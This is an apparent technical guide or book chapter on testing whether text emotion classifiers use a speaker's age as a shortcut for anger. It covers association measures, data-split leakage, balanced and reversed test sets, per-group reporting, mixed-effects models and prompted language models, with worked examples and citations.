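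*Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) examined 26 datasets recorded in laboratories, with 1,121 participants. Seven of the papers that introduced these datasets gave no ages. All but one of the mean ages reported in the others were between 20 and 30, probably because researchers had recruited their own students. The study left out collections of text from the web, such as Amazon and IMDB reviews, because they carry no information about the writers. A developer who trains an anger classifier on public text will therefore probably have no ages to check.

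Age coverage has improved in only some datasets. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) names a few that cover older faces well, including FACES, LifeSpan and ElderReact. But *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) still describes coverage of age and other demographic characteristics as limited and uneven. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the developers of a face classifier for anger, fear, calm and surprise had no demographic records for their 20,940 images, so they had to estimate ages with software before they could check the classifier for unfairness by age.

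A missing age group is a separate problem from a link between age and anger. If a dataset contains nobody over 60, a classifier can't learn from it that people over 60 are angry, and the table will show no such correlation. But the firm also won't know how the classifier scores older customers, so it shouldn't treat the lack of a correlation as evidence that the classifier works for them.

### Measuring the link

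Once the firm has the ages, it counts the messages in each of the four groups. Several measures can summarise the resulting table.

The *correlation* between two yes-or-no variables runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, the firm multiplies the two cells that fit the rule "older means angry", subtracts the product of the two cells that conflict with it, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

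(450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 0.8.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of anger in the two age groups. The odds are 450/50 = 9 for older speakers and 50/450 = 1/9 for younger ones, so the ratio is 81, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54 to 122. Its natural logarithm, 4.39, is the difference between the constructed model's log-odds of anger for an older speaker and for a younger one.

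*Mutual information* is how much knowing the speaker's age reduces uncertainty about the label. Half of the messages are angry, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Within each age group, 90% of the messages share a label, which leaves 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits.

These measures can give conflicting results when anger is rare. In a hypothetical variant with 10,000 messages, 450 of the 5,000 messages from older speakers are angry, but only 6 of the 5,000 from younger speakers are.

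| | Constructed data | Variant with rare anger |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Odds ratio | 81 | 82 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | 50% | 95% |
| Best accuracy from age alone | 90% | 95% |
| Average recall of "older means angry" | 90% | 76% |

The odds ratio is a better guide than the correlation to the weight a model would learn, because it doesn't depend on how common anger is. A firm that looked only at the correlation would think the link in the variant was weak. Developers often discard calm messages at random until the two labels are equally frequent. This doesn't change the odds ratio or the relationship between age and anger, but in the variant it would raise the correlation from 0.21 to about 0.58.

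A chi-squared test checks whether the link could be an accident of a small sample. It gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if age and anger were unrelated. For a table with four cells, the test statistic is the number of messages multiplied by the square of the correlation, here 1,000 × 0.64 = 640. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a credible explanation.

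A statistically significant link can still be small. With 1,000 messages, a correlation of 0.062 would pass the test, though it corresponds to anger rates of about 53% and 47% in the two age groups. The test also assumes that the messages are independent. If 100 customers wrote ten messages each, the firm should treat each customer as the unit of analysis, or the result will look more certain than it is.

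Most firms will also want to check other variables, such as region, product, message length and time of day. If a firm tests 20 variables at the 5% level, and they are unrelated to each other and to anger, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each variable is then tested at the 0.25% level, which raises the smallest detectable correlation in 1,000 messages from 0.062 to 0.096. The constructed link would remain significant after a correction for millions of tests.

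### How well age alone predicts the label

A link between age and anger can be statistically significant but too weak to help a model much. To measure how much it helps, the firm can predict each label from the speaker's age group alone. In the constructed data, this gives 90% accuracy. The firm should compare its classifier with that score rather than with the 50% expected by chance, because a classifier that is right on 90% of held-out messages may be using only the speaker's age.

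Researchers have applied the same reasoning for longer in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to do this reliably without reading the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small language model on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. It reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences, and the same kind of model reached 61.6% with only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3% by chance. The people who wrote the hypotheses had often produced a contradiction by negating the premise, as in "Nobody is in a pool", so a model could get many of the answers from the hypothesis's wording alone.

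Román Jaimes argues that 61.6% is the proper baseline, and that a model with accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% is probably relying on misleading patterns. The same kind of baseline works for age, but a score below it doesn't always mean that the model relies on age. In the constructed example, a model that follows only the anger cue scores 85%, which is below the age-only baseline. The firm can use the baseline to see how much accuracy age could account for, but not whether a particular model uses age. A model that beats the baseline may also get part of its score from age.

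Accuracy can hide the link entirely when anger is rare. In the variant above, always answering "calm" is right 95% of the time, and knowing the speaker's age doesn't improve on that, because even older speakers are calm in 91% of their messages. *Unweighted average recall* avoids the problem by calculating the share of each label's messages that a model gets right, then averaging those shares. By this measure, "older means angry" scores 76% in the variant, compared with 50% for a rule that ignored the message.

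The age-only score doesn't reveal which words could carry the link. For that, the firm can measure the association between each word and the label. Román Jaimes uses a score that combines how often a word w occurs with a label l and how much the word raises the label's probability:

log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common words from dominating. With the raw count, the top phrase for contradictions in SNLI was "in the", although only 42% of the hypotheses that contained it were contradictions. With the logarithm, the top phrase was "nobody is", which occurred in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions.

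To check for a link with age, the firm should compute the score over all messages and then within each age group. Suppose an expression appears in 20% of older speakers' messages and 2% of younger speakers', whether or not the messages are angry. In the constructed data, it would occur in 91 angry messages and 19 calm ones, so 83% of its uses would be in angry messages and its score would be about 2.3. Among older speakers, though, 90 of the 100 messages with the expression are angry, which matches the 90% rate for all older speakers' messages, so the score within that group is zero. An expression whose association with anger disappears within age groups is a proxy for age, while a word such as "furious" should keep most of its association in both groups. The method works only for words and phrases that the firm can count, but later work has developed automatic searches for less obvious patterns.

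### When nobody recorded the speakers' ages

A firm that doesn't know its customers' ages can survey them, check its account records or guess from the text. Customers who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, particularly if the angriest ones ignore anything the firm sends them. Some people also misstate their age. For *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) had to remove posts from one of their datasets because the people who wrote them were pretending to be minors. Account records usually contain a date of birth, but it belongs to the account holder, who may not be the person writing. If a daughter takes over her elderly mother's correspondence once a dispute becomes serious, the firm will label the daughter's angry messages with her mother's age.

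Guessing age from the text takes little effort but is unreliable. Chen and colleagues trained models on either online conversations or blog posts to place English-speaking writers in one of three age bands (13–17, 23–27 and 33–47). RoBERTa, the best of the neural models, was right for 65% of the writers in new conversations and 76% in new blogs. Its accuracy fell to 37% on conversations after training on blogs, and to 38% on blogs after training on conversations, close to what it would have achieved by always choosing the most common band.

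The models used all of a writer's posts, which is far more text than one customer message. But the oldest writers were 47, and it might be easier to distinguish people under 30 from people over 60. Topics explain some of the difficulty of predicting age. In the conversations, home and furniture was a leading topic only for people in their thirties, and a model that had learned this would be of little help to a firm that sells furniture to customers of all ages.

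Current language models don't remove the problem. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six of them three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 94% of the matches right. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35% (random guessing would get 33%). These three usually attributed the 17-year-old's answer, which was formal and hedged, to one of the adults. When the models had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without a list of options, even the most accurate came close in only a third of its attempts.

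Lee used only three texts and chose them because the writers' styles went against stereotype, so the error rates are a poor guide to how models would perform on ordinary messages. The weakest models most often mistook the 17-year-old for the 28-year-old, which would not matter to a firm comparing people under 30 with people over 60. The direction of the errors is more troubling, because it suggests that some models treat formality as a sign of age. The firm also could not rely on keeping only the guesses a model was sure of, because in five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong.

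Errors in guessed age usually make the link look weaker than it is. Suppose a predictor puts a speaker in the right age group 80% of the time, whatever the speaker's age and mood. The 500 messages it assigns to older speakers would include 360 of the 450 older-angry ones and 10 of the 50 younger-angry ones, so only 74% of them would be angry, instead of 90%. If the predictor is right in a share r of cases, the correlation shrinks by a factor of 2r − 1:

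| Age guesses that are right | Correlation | Odds ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 81 | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 0.48 | 8.1 | 0.17 bits |
| 73% | 0.37 | 4.7 | 0.10 bits |
| 60% | 0.16 | 1.9 | 0.02 bits |

Jansen and colleagues' best model reached 73% accuracy on single utterances. At that accuracy, the odds ratio falls from 81 to less than 5.

A firm that knows r can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the correlation by 2r − 1, which gives 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 for the 80% predictor. But it has to measure r on messages from its own customers whose ages it knows. If it used a figure of 90% from the predictor's original dataset, it would calculate 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and still underestimate the link. Researchers who study faces have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) added ages to AffectNet, a large collection of facial expressions, using a model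 whose average error was about five years on other image collections. An error of that size would rarely cause a 25-year-old to be labelled as over 60.

The uncorrected figure, 0.48, is also useful because an anger classifier can exploit age only as far as the text reveals it. If the age predictor infers age from style about as well as the classifier could, 0.48 is roughly the strength of the link the classifier could use.

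The correction fails when the age predictor's errors depend on anger. Suppose that age and anger are unrelated, with 250 messages in each combination of age group and anger, but that angry customers write more formally and the predictor treats formality as a sign of older age. It classifies 80% of the calm messages correctly in both age groups. Among the angry messages, it assigns 90% of those from older speakers and 40% of those from younger speakers to the older group. The predicted ages would then have a correlation of 0.15 with anger, although the true ages have none. Swearing could instead hide part of a real link, because the predictor might classify older customers who swear in anger as younger.

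### Data splits that hide a confound

A random split can leave the training and test sets with more in common than the developers realise. In *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*, Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018) made a minor change to the split of a popular database for recognising emotion in speech, and accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points. They concluded that the classifier had learned what the speakers said instead of the emotion in their voices.

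This can happen when actors read from a fixed list of sentences and each sentence goes with one emotion. The creators of the corpus eNTERFACE'05, for example, wrote its sentences to express particular emotions, according to *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026). If the same sentences occur in training and testing, a classifier can recognise a sentence and give the emotion paired with it in training. It can't do that if every test sentence is new.

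Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Labels*, demonstrated the effect on recordings of people reading aloud while they memorised letters. The task was to classify mental load as low, medium or high from the voice. They transcribed the 1,800 recordings and found only 81 different sentences. They then predicted the load of each test recording from its sentence alone, using that sentence's most common label in the training data. This gave an unweighted average recall of 0.57, compared with 0.33 by chance. After they split the data again by sentence, the recall fell to 0.33. The recall of HuBERT, a large speech model, fell from 0.74 to 0.52, so it had probably used the sentences too.

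Pešán and colleagues also examined IEMOCAP, a widely used emotion corpus of scripted and improvised scenes performed by ten actors. They took 5,502 utterances labelled angry, happy, sad or neutral. Predicting the most common emotion for each scenario, without using the words or sound of the utterance, gave an average recall of 0.62, where chance was 0.25. Predicting from transcripts gave 0.61, and published models that used the sound scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Most of the speech models' score could therefore be reached without audio, but this doesn't prove that those models ignored the voice, since the researchers did not split IEMOCAP again. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) also reports that models using only the words often matched or beat models using the sound.

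An anger classifier for text is supposed to use the words, so relying on wording is not a fault in itself. The scenario in IEMOCAP is a closer parallel to age, because it predicts the label well but isn't evidence of how a particular person feels.

Emotion labels can also be linked to individual speakers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retrained seven speech-emotion models from five published papers and tested each on speakers from its training data and on new speakers. Accuracy was lower on the new speakers in all 21 comparisons, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The largest drop, from 88.1% to 25.0%, occurred on a corpus with only four speakers. The smallest was for a model built on wav2vec2, which had been pretrained on a large amount of other speech.

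Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drops in performance mainly to models memorising speakers. But every actor in these corpora performs every emotion, so recognising the actor would not be enough to identify the emotion. The models may instead have learned how each actor sounds when angry. On the smallest corpus, the stricter test also left only three speakers to train on, which would lower any model's performance. For several models, the ordinary split put altered copies of the same recording in both the training and test data.

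In depression detection, by contrast, a model can get the answer by recognising the speaker, because each person either has the diagnosis or doesn't. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) compares tests on familiar and unfamiliar speakers while keeping the amount of data the same. Accuracy was much higher on familiar speakers. With speech features that barely revealed who was talking, accuracy was only 62% to 67%.

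Customer messages can contain both kinds of overlap. Sixty people may send the same template letter from a consumer organisation, or one customer may send 30 angry messages about a single bill. The firm should keep all copies of a letter, and all messages from one customer, on the same side of the split. The model then can't improve its test score by recognising a letter or a person, but the link between age and anger remains, so the firm still needs test messages in which the two are linked differently. It can look for these by making the four-cell table for each region and month. If the link is equally strong in every region and month, the firm will have to collect more messages from calm older customers and angry younger ones.

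## Testing the model where age and anger come apart

After training its classifier, the firm needs to find out whether the model is using age as a shortcut for detecting anger. Held-out messages can't show this, because they contain the same link between age and anger as the training data. A useful test has to give more weight to calm messages from older customers and angry messages from younger ones, since these go against that link.

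### Building balanced and reversed test sets

Suppose the firm has set aside another 1,000 messages with the same make-up as its training data. It can build the other test sets by leaving messages out, without changing any text or label:

| Test set | Older-angry | Older-calm | Younger-angry | Younger-calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same make-up | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
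| Reversed | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 100 |

For the balanced set, the firm keeps all 100 conflicting examples and draws 50 messages at random from each of the other two groups. For the reversed set, it draws messages so that 10% of those from older speakers and 90% of those from younger speakers are angry. In all three sets, half of the messages are angry and half come from older speakers, so only the link between age and anger changes.

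The firm should keep those two shares fixed because accuracy can change even when only the share of angry messages changes. Suppose a model ignores age and flags 95% of angry messages and 25% of calm ones. It is right 85% of the time when half of the messages are angry, but only 79% when a fifth are. A firm that compared two such test sets might wrongly blame a shortcut for the difference.

Subsampling wastes most of the held-out messages. The firm can avoid this by measuring accuracy in each group and weighting the results. If a share b of older speakers' messages and a share 1 − b of younger speakers' messages are angry, then

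accuracy = b × (accuracy on messages that fit "older means angry") + (1 − b) × (accuracy on conflicting examples),

where each accuracy in brackets is the average over two groups. Plotted against b, this is a straight line. The line is flat for the anger cue alone and runs from 0% to 100% for a model that always follows age. The weighted figure uses all 1,000 messages, although it can't be very precise when only 100 of them are conflicting examples.

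### How far accuracy falls when the link changes

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, used subsampling to vary such a link in both the training data and the test data. Their classifier predicted from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. The confound was gender, which the researchers inferred from first names. They started with 6,000 users, split equally among the four combinations of city and gender. They then drew samples in which between 10% and 90% of the men were New Yorkers, keeping half of all users male and half in New York. The most extreme pairing, 90% in training and 10% in testing, matches the reversal in the constructed example, where the correlation goes from 0.8 to −0.8.

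The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. When the correlations in training and testing differed by 0.6 or more, it was up to about 20 percentage points less accurate than a version that corrected for gender during training (by back-door adjustment). When the correlations were the same, the corrected version was at most about 2 points less accurate than the others. A developer who tested only on data with the same correlation as the training data would therefore have slightly preferred the uncorrected classifier.

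The uncorrected classifier gave low weights to words associated with gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", so a search for unusually large weights could have missed the shortcut. A strong link between gender and city can also reverse the sign of a word's weight. Landeiro and Culotta counted the words that predicted one city in the whole sample but the other among men and among women. The count rose quickly as the link approached its extremes.

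The same could happen to swear words in an anger classifier. Suppose younger customers swear in 40% of their angry messages and 30% of their calm ones, while older customers swear in 20% and 2%. Swearing is then a sign of anger in both age groups. But in the constructed training data, swear words would appear in 110 angry messages and 136 calm ones, so a model that used only swearing as input would treat it as a sign of calm.

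The size of the problem depends on two links, which Landeiro and Culotta illustrate with linear regression. Suppose a label y depends on a word x and a confound z:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z.

Suppose also that the word partly predicts the confound, so that z = δ₀ + δ₁x. A regression that leaves out z gives the word a weight of β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of β₁. The error, β₂δ₁, is the strength of the link between confound and label multiplied by the strength of the link between confound and word, so it is zero if either link is zero. This fits their results for Yelp reviews, where varying the link between the reviewer's gender and the review's sentiment had only a very weak effect on accuracy, probably because the reviews contained little information about gender. A classifier trained to predict gender from them reached an F1 of just 0.64.

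The effect was also weaker when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative and the confound was whether the film was a horror film. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to horror films making up only about 18% of the total. If half of all reviews are positive, the correlation between genre and sentiment is only 0.37 even when 90% of the horror reviews are positive. But a small effect on overall accuracy can hide serious harm to a small group. If 18% of a firm's messages came from older customers and half of those were calm, a model could misjudge every calm message from an older customer and lose only 9 percentage points of accuracy.

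The correlation between a confound and a label can also change on its own. In another experiment, Landeiro and Culotta trained a classifier to identify the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets. The confound was whether a tweet was about healthcare. The training tweets were from late 2013, and the test tweets were from other members between 2014 and 2016. The correlation between topic and party differed by as much as 0.4 between the two periods. The uncorrected classifier's F1 was 0.785 with no shift and 0.64 with the largest shift. The corrected version scored about 8 points higher at that shift, so the changing correlation probably explains much of the drop, though politicians' vocabulary must also have changed in other ways.

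In the Canadian Parliament experiment, where the change of government completely reversed the link, the researchers began with training data from the earlier parliament only, then added members of the later one a few at a time. The uncorrected classifier was among the slowest to improve, although it eventually matched one trained on a balanced subsample. A firm whose older customers were all angry would, like the researchers at the start, have no conflicting examples. It would have to collect some to test its model.

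These classifiers only registered which words were present. On Twitter they had up to 3,200 tweets per person, which reveal far more about someone than one customer message does. The experiments show how a test can expose a shortcut, but they don't show how large the drop would be for a modern anger classifier.

### Shortcuts in words, style and topics

The experiment with formal and casual comments by Zhou and colleagues was one of several on the same emotion data. In another, they added "honestly" to every excitement comment and no neutral ones, with intermediate shares for joy and amusement. They repeated this with 15 phrases of similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". They also opened each comment with a sentence naming a country or a city, and had a language model rewrite comments in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table gives the average F1 across the four emotions,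 first with the same link as in training and then with the link reversed:

| Misleading cue | BERT | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.76 → 0.44 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.49 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | 0.83 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Country or city | 0.85 → 0.42 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
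| Formal or casual | 0.81 → 0.31 | 0.71 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.40 | 0.74 → 0.42 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.26 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.57 → 0.20 |

The countries and cities in the test comments did not appear in the training comments, so BERT must have learned something about the two categories beyond the specific names. An anger classifier that learns a shortcut from "wanna" and "uni" might likewise apply it to youthful expressions that were not in its training data. Place names barely affected the Llama models, which Zhou and colleagues trained further on the same comments, but reversing the style lowered their scores by 31 to 37 points. This second result is more worrying for age, which shows largely through style, though some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself.

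Topics can mislead a model too. Zhou and colleagues combined reviews of a beer's mouthfeel with reviews of its smell, and trained BERT to predict only the mouthfeel rating. When the two ratings always agreed in training, accuracy was 91.2% on similar reviews and 69.5% on reviews where they disagreed. An anger classifier could go wrong in the same way if older customers often write about a product that annoys everybody.

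Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, ran an even harsher test on detectors of false news. They trained the detectors only on items that fitted a misleading link and tested them only on items that conflicted with it. To create the links, they had a language model rewrite true and false items with, for example, positive or negative sentiment, or a formal or informal tone. Over 16 datasets, the average accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell from 80.2% in ordinary tests to 19.2% when sentiment was the misleading cue and 6.7% when tone was. A firm with 10% conflicting examples in its training data should expect a smaller drop, because these detectors were trained without any.

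They also tested age as a cue by asking the language model to rewrite items as a young or an elderly author would, and DeBERTa still scored 74.6%. But the rewriting mostly failed, so this score is not good evidence that age is harmless. Human experts who judged the age or gender implied by the rewritten texts agreed with the intended one barely more often than chance (an average kappa of 0.035, where 1 is perfect agreement).

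Wan and colleagues also looked for misleading links in existing datasets without rewriting anything. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa reached 89.7% after training on a random sample. After training on an equally large sample in which sentiment matched the label, it reached 31.0% on test items in which sentiment didn't match. A firm that retrains its model on subsamples also needs a random sample of the same size for comparison, because a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself.

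### What to report for each group

Accuracy on a balanced or reversed set can still hide a shortcut if the firm uses a different threshold from the one in the test. In the version of the constructed example where style suggests the right age group 80% of the time, the model is 85% accurate in every group at a threshold of 0.5, but not at other thresholds. The table gives the share of each group's messages that it would flag:

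| Group | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older-angry | 97% | 85% | 68% |
| Older-calm | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| Younger-angry | 88% | 85% | 17% |
| Younger-calm | 32% | 15% | 3% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the false-alarm rate (the share of calm messages that the model flags as angry) is 83% for older speakers and 32% for younger ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the model finds 68% of older speakers' angry messages but only 17% of younger speakers'. Worst-group accuracy is 17% at both thresholds, although accuracy on the 1,000 held-out messages is still about 80%.

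The firm should therefore report worst-group accuracy, as well as each group's accuracy and false-alarm rate at the threshold it plans to use. It should also plot each group's scores to see how a different threshold would change the results. If it ranks messages by score, the scores matter more than any yes-or-no decision. The model's confidence can't replace these checks, since Wan and colleagues' detectors became more confident as their predictions got worse.

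Figures for single groups need more data than firms may expect. A random test set of 1,000 messages contains only 50 calm messages from older customers. If the model is right on 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) = ±10 percentage points.

The true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 75% or as high as 95%. With 400 messages in each group, the margin of error shrinks to ±3.5 points for one group's accuracy and is about ±5 points for the difference between two groups.

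Small groups also make worst-group accuracy look lower than it is, because the lowest of four noisy results is usually below that group's true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 85% in all four groups and the firm tested 50 messages from each, the lowest result would average about 80%. With 400 messages per group, it would average about 83%.

The firm would have to label about 8,000 randomly chosen messages to find 400 calm ones from older customers. It could label fewer by searching where such messages are more common, perhaps in its general chat. It should not select only messages that the classifier has scored as calm, because the test would then leave out the calm messages that the classifier wrongly scored as angry.

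### Predicting age from the anger score

The firm can also reverse the test and measure how well the anger score predicts the speaker's age, using only calm messages. Across all the constructed data, even a perfect anger detector would score older speakers higher on average, because they wrote most of the angry messages. Among calm messages, a model that responds only to anger should give both age groups similar scores on average.

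A suitable measure is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen calm message from an older customer scores higher than one from a younger customer, with ties counting as half:

| Model | Accuracy on balanced test set | AUC for age among calm messages |
|---|---|---|
| Anger cue alone | 85% | 0.50 |
| Anger cue and age, with age legible 80% of the time | 85% | 0.72 |
| Anger cue and age, with age always legible | 50% | 1.00 |

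The AUC distinguishes the models in the top two rows, which accuracy at the usual threshold doesn't do. It also needs less data than the accuracy figures above, because it uses every difference in score, not just those that cross the threshold. The random test set has 50 calm messages from older customers and 450 from younger ones. If age made no difference to the scores, the AUC would usually fall between about 0.42 and 0.58, so a result of 0.72 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The firm can repeat the test on angry messages.

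Wan and colleagues used a similar idea to find out what their detectors had learned. They trained DeBERTa to detect false news on data where sentiment correlated with the label, then tested it on two sentiment datasets labelled by other researchers. Its accuracy at classifying sentiment had risen by as much as 26.7%, although it had not been trained for that task. If an anger classifier could sort calm customers by age, that would similarly suggest it had learned to detect age.

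A high AUC doesn't prove that the model responds to age itself. Calm messages from older customers may contain mild irritation that the labels miss, or they may more often be about broken appliances, which the model also associates with anger. The firm can reduce the first problem by asking annotators to rate anger on a scale instead of choosing between two labels, and the second by comparing messages about the same product.

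### When one customer sends several messages

The margins of error above assume that every message comes from a different person. Customers who are still waiting for an answer often write again, and a customer with an unusual style may cause the same error each time. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per customer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same customer. If 40 customers send ten messages each and ρ is 0.3, the 400 messages give about as much information as 108 independent ones. The margin of error for an accuracy of 85% then grows from ±3.5 to ±6.7 points.

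A linear mixed-effects model can separate the effect of age from the peculiarities of individual customers. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, applied such models to the scores of speech classifiers. Adapted to the firm's problem, the equation is

score = μ + d × angry + β × older + customer effect + residual,

where "angry" and "older" are 1 or 0. The average score of a calm message from a younger customer is μ. Anger raises the score by d, and belonging to the older group raises it by β when the label is the same. The customer effect captures whatever all of one person's messages have in common, and the residual is the remaining variation between messages.

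The firm should use log-odds as the score, because the cues in the constructed model add up on that scale. With age legible 80% of the time, anger would raise the score by about 2.43 (d) and age by about 1.26 (β), roughly half as much, even though the model is 85% accurate in every group. A customer's age group is the same in all of their messages, so the precision of β depends mainly on the number of customers. One message from each of 400 customers would therefore give a much more precise estimate than ten messages from each of 40.

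Sahidullah and colleagues point out that you can't tell from an error rate where a problem comes from. If errors increase, the scores of calm messages may have risen, those of angry messages may have fallen, or both. The researchers illustrate this with two detectors of machine-generated voices, adding noise to only the real voices or only the fake ones in training. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. It was at most 0.22% when they added noise to the same class in testing, but above 99.8% when they added it to the other class, which means the detectors got almost every voice wrong.

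Changing the loudness in the same ways never raised the error rate above 10%. The regression confirmed the difference. For the simpler detector, the coefficients were 0.533 for noise and 0.120 for whether the voice was real, compared with 0.002 for loudness and 0.806 for whether the voice was real. The experiment used sound and a confound that the researchers had added, but the regression equation doesn't depend on either.

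They also used recorded characteristics such as gender, which are more similar to a customer's age. A different model scored how likely it was that two recordings came from the same speaker. In the regression, the score was on average 0.534 higher when the recordings came from the same speaker, but only 0.009 higher when the speakers had the same gender. Yet the equal error rate rose from 0.69% to 1.59% when the test paired different speakers of the same gender instead of speakers of different genders. A small average effect can cause many errors if scores lie close to the threshold, so the firm needs to measure error rates as well as run the regression.

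If older customers' angry messages really are angrier than younger customers', β will include that difference. The firm can check for this by estimating β separately for calm and angry messages, much as Sahidullah and colleagues did for fake and real voices in one analysis.

### Language models that classify from a prompt

A firm can also skip training and ask a general language model whether each message is angry. A model that never receives the firm's records can't learn any link between age and anger in them. This may explain why the two language models that Wan and colleagues prompted, a Mistral model and Llama 3, did about as well on the altered news items as on the originals. Mistral's average accuracy was 53.9% on the originals and between 51.9% and 54.5% on the altered items. Llama 3's was 58.8% on the originals and between 52.6% and 56.9% on the altered items.

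Wan and colleagues conclude that prompted models are less prone to superficial cues. But the researchers had not trained these models on the misleading link, and the models were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The result provides little evidence about newer and more capable models, or about prompts that contain examples.

A prompted model may still associate age with anger because of its training text. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines false statements that language models produce because of misleading associations in their training text. The models made these errors confidently and consistently, and larger models still made them. If the model mislabels emotions in the same way, the firm won't discover the association by asking it how sure it is or by repeating the question.

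Labelled examples in a prompt can also teach a model misleading links between features and labels. Tang and colleagues (2023) put misleading cues into the labelled examples they gave language models. According to the summary in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025), the models picked up these links. Zhou and colleagues describe the cues as simple features inserted mechanically, so the experiment doesn't show whether a speaker's style would have the same effect.

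A firm could create a link between age and anger this way without noticing. If it drew eight examples at random from the constructed training data, there would be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none was a conflicting example. In that case, all the angry examples would come from older customers and all the calm ones from younger ones.

To test for this, the firm can write three prompts with eight examples each. The first has four angry messages from older customers and four calm ones from younger customers, the second has two messages from each combination of age and emotion, and the third has four angry messages from younger customers and four calm ones from older customers. The firm then runs all three on the same balanced test set. If calm messages from older customers get higher anger scores with the first prompt than with the third, the examples are influencing how the model treats age. The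 firm should repeat the comparison with other examples and in other orders, because any eight messages also differ in ways unrelated to age. It should also try a prompt with no examples, since any gap between age groups there can't have come from the examples.

### Testing a model without its training data

A firm that buys a classifier or uses a language model from another company usually can't inspect the training data. It can still measure accuracy in each group, predict age from the scores of calm messages and fit the mixed-effects model. These tests need only the model's scores and a set of messages with known labels and speaker ages.

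The firm doesn't know whether older or younger customers were angry more often in the training data, so it can't tell which test set reverses the link. It should build one test set in which 90% of older customers' messages and 10% of younger customers' are angry, and another with those percentages swapped. Suppose the model is 92% accurate on the first and 78% on the second. By the earlier equation for accuracy, it is right on about 94% of the messages that fit "older means angry" and 76% of those that conflict with it. The firm can then conclude, without knowing the link in the training data, that the model makes errors more often when older customers are calm or younger ones are angry.

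Without the training data, the firm can't repeat Landeiro and Culotta's experiment, in which they trained the same classifier on data with links of different strengths. It also can't use the version of Sahidullah and colleagues' method that first measures how well a suspect characteristic, such as background noise, predicts the label in that data.

If the firm's test messages came from a public dataset, the developer may already have trained the model on them. A model that had memorised the calm messages from older customers would pass every test above. The firm can avoid this problem by using messages that customers wrote after the model's release.

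## Rewriting the same message in an older or a younger voice

When calm messages from older customers score higher for anger than calm messages from younger ones, the cause may be the messages' subject or unlabelled irritation rather than age. A *counterfactual pair* controls for both by giving the model two versions of one message that suggest different ages but express the same level of anger. The product, the complaint and the facts stay the same.

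In the constructed example, a calm message scores 0.61 in an older voice and 0.02 in a younger one. A model that used only the anger cue would give both versions 0.15.

Comparing older and younger versions of the same message directly measures the classifier's response to style. If style suggests the right age group 80% of the time, a message scores 2.09 higher in log-odds in an older style than in a younger one, while the mixed-effects model would find a difference of 1.26 between older and younger customers.

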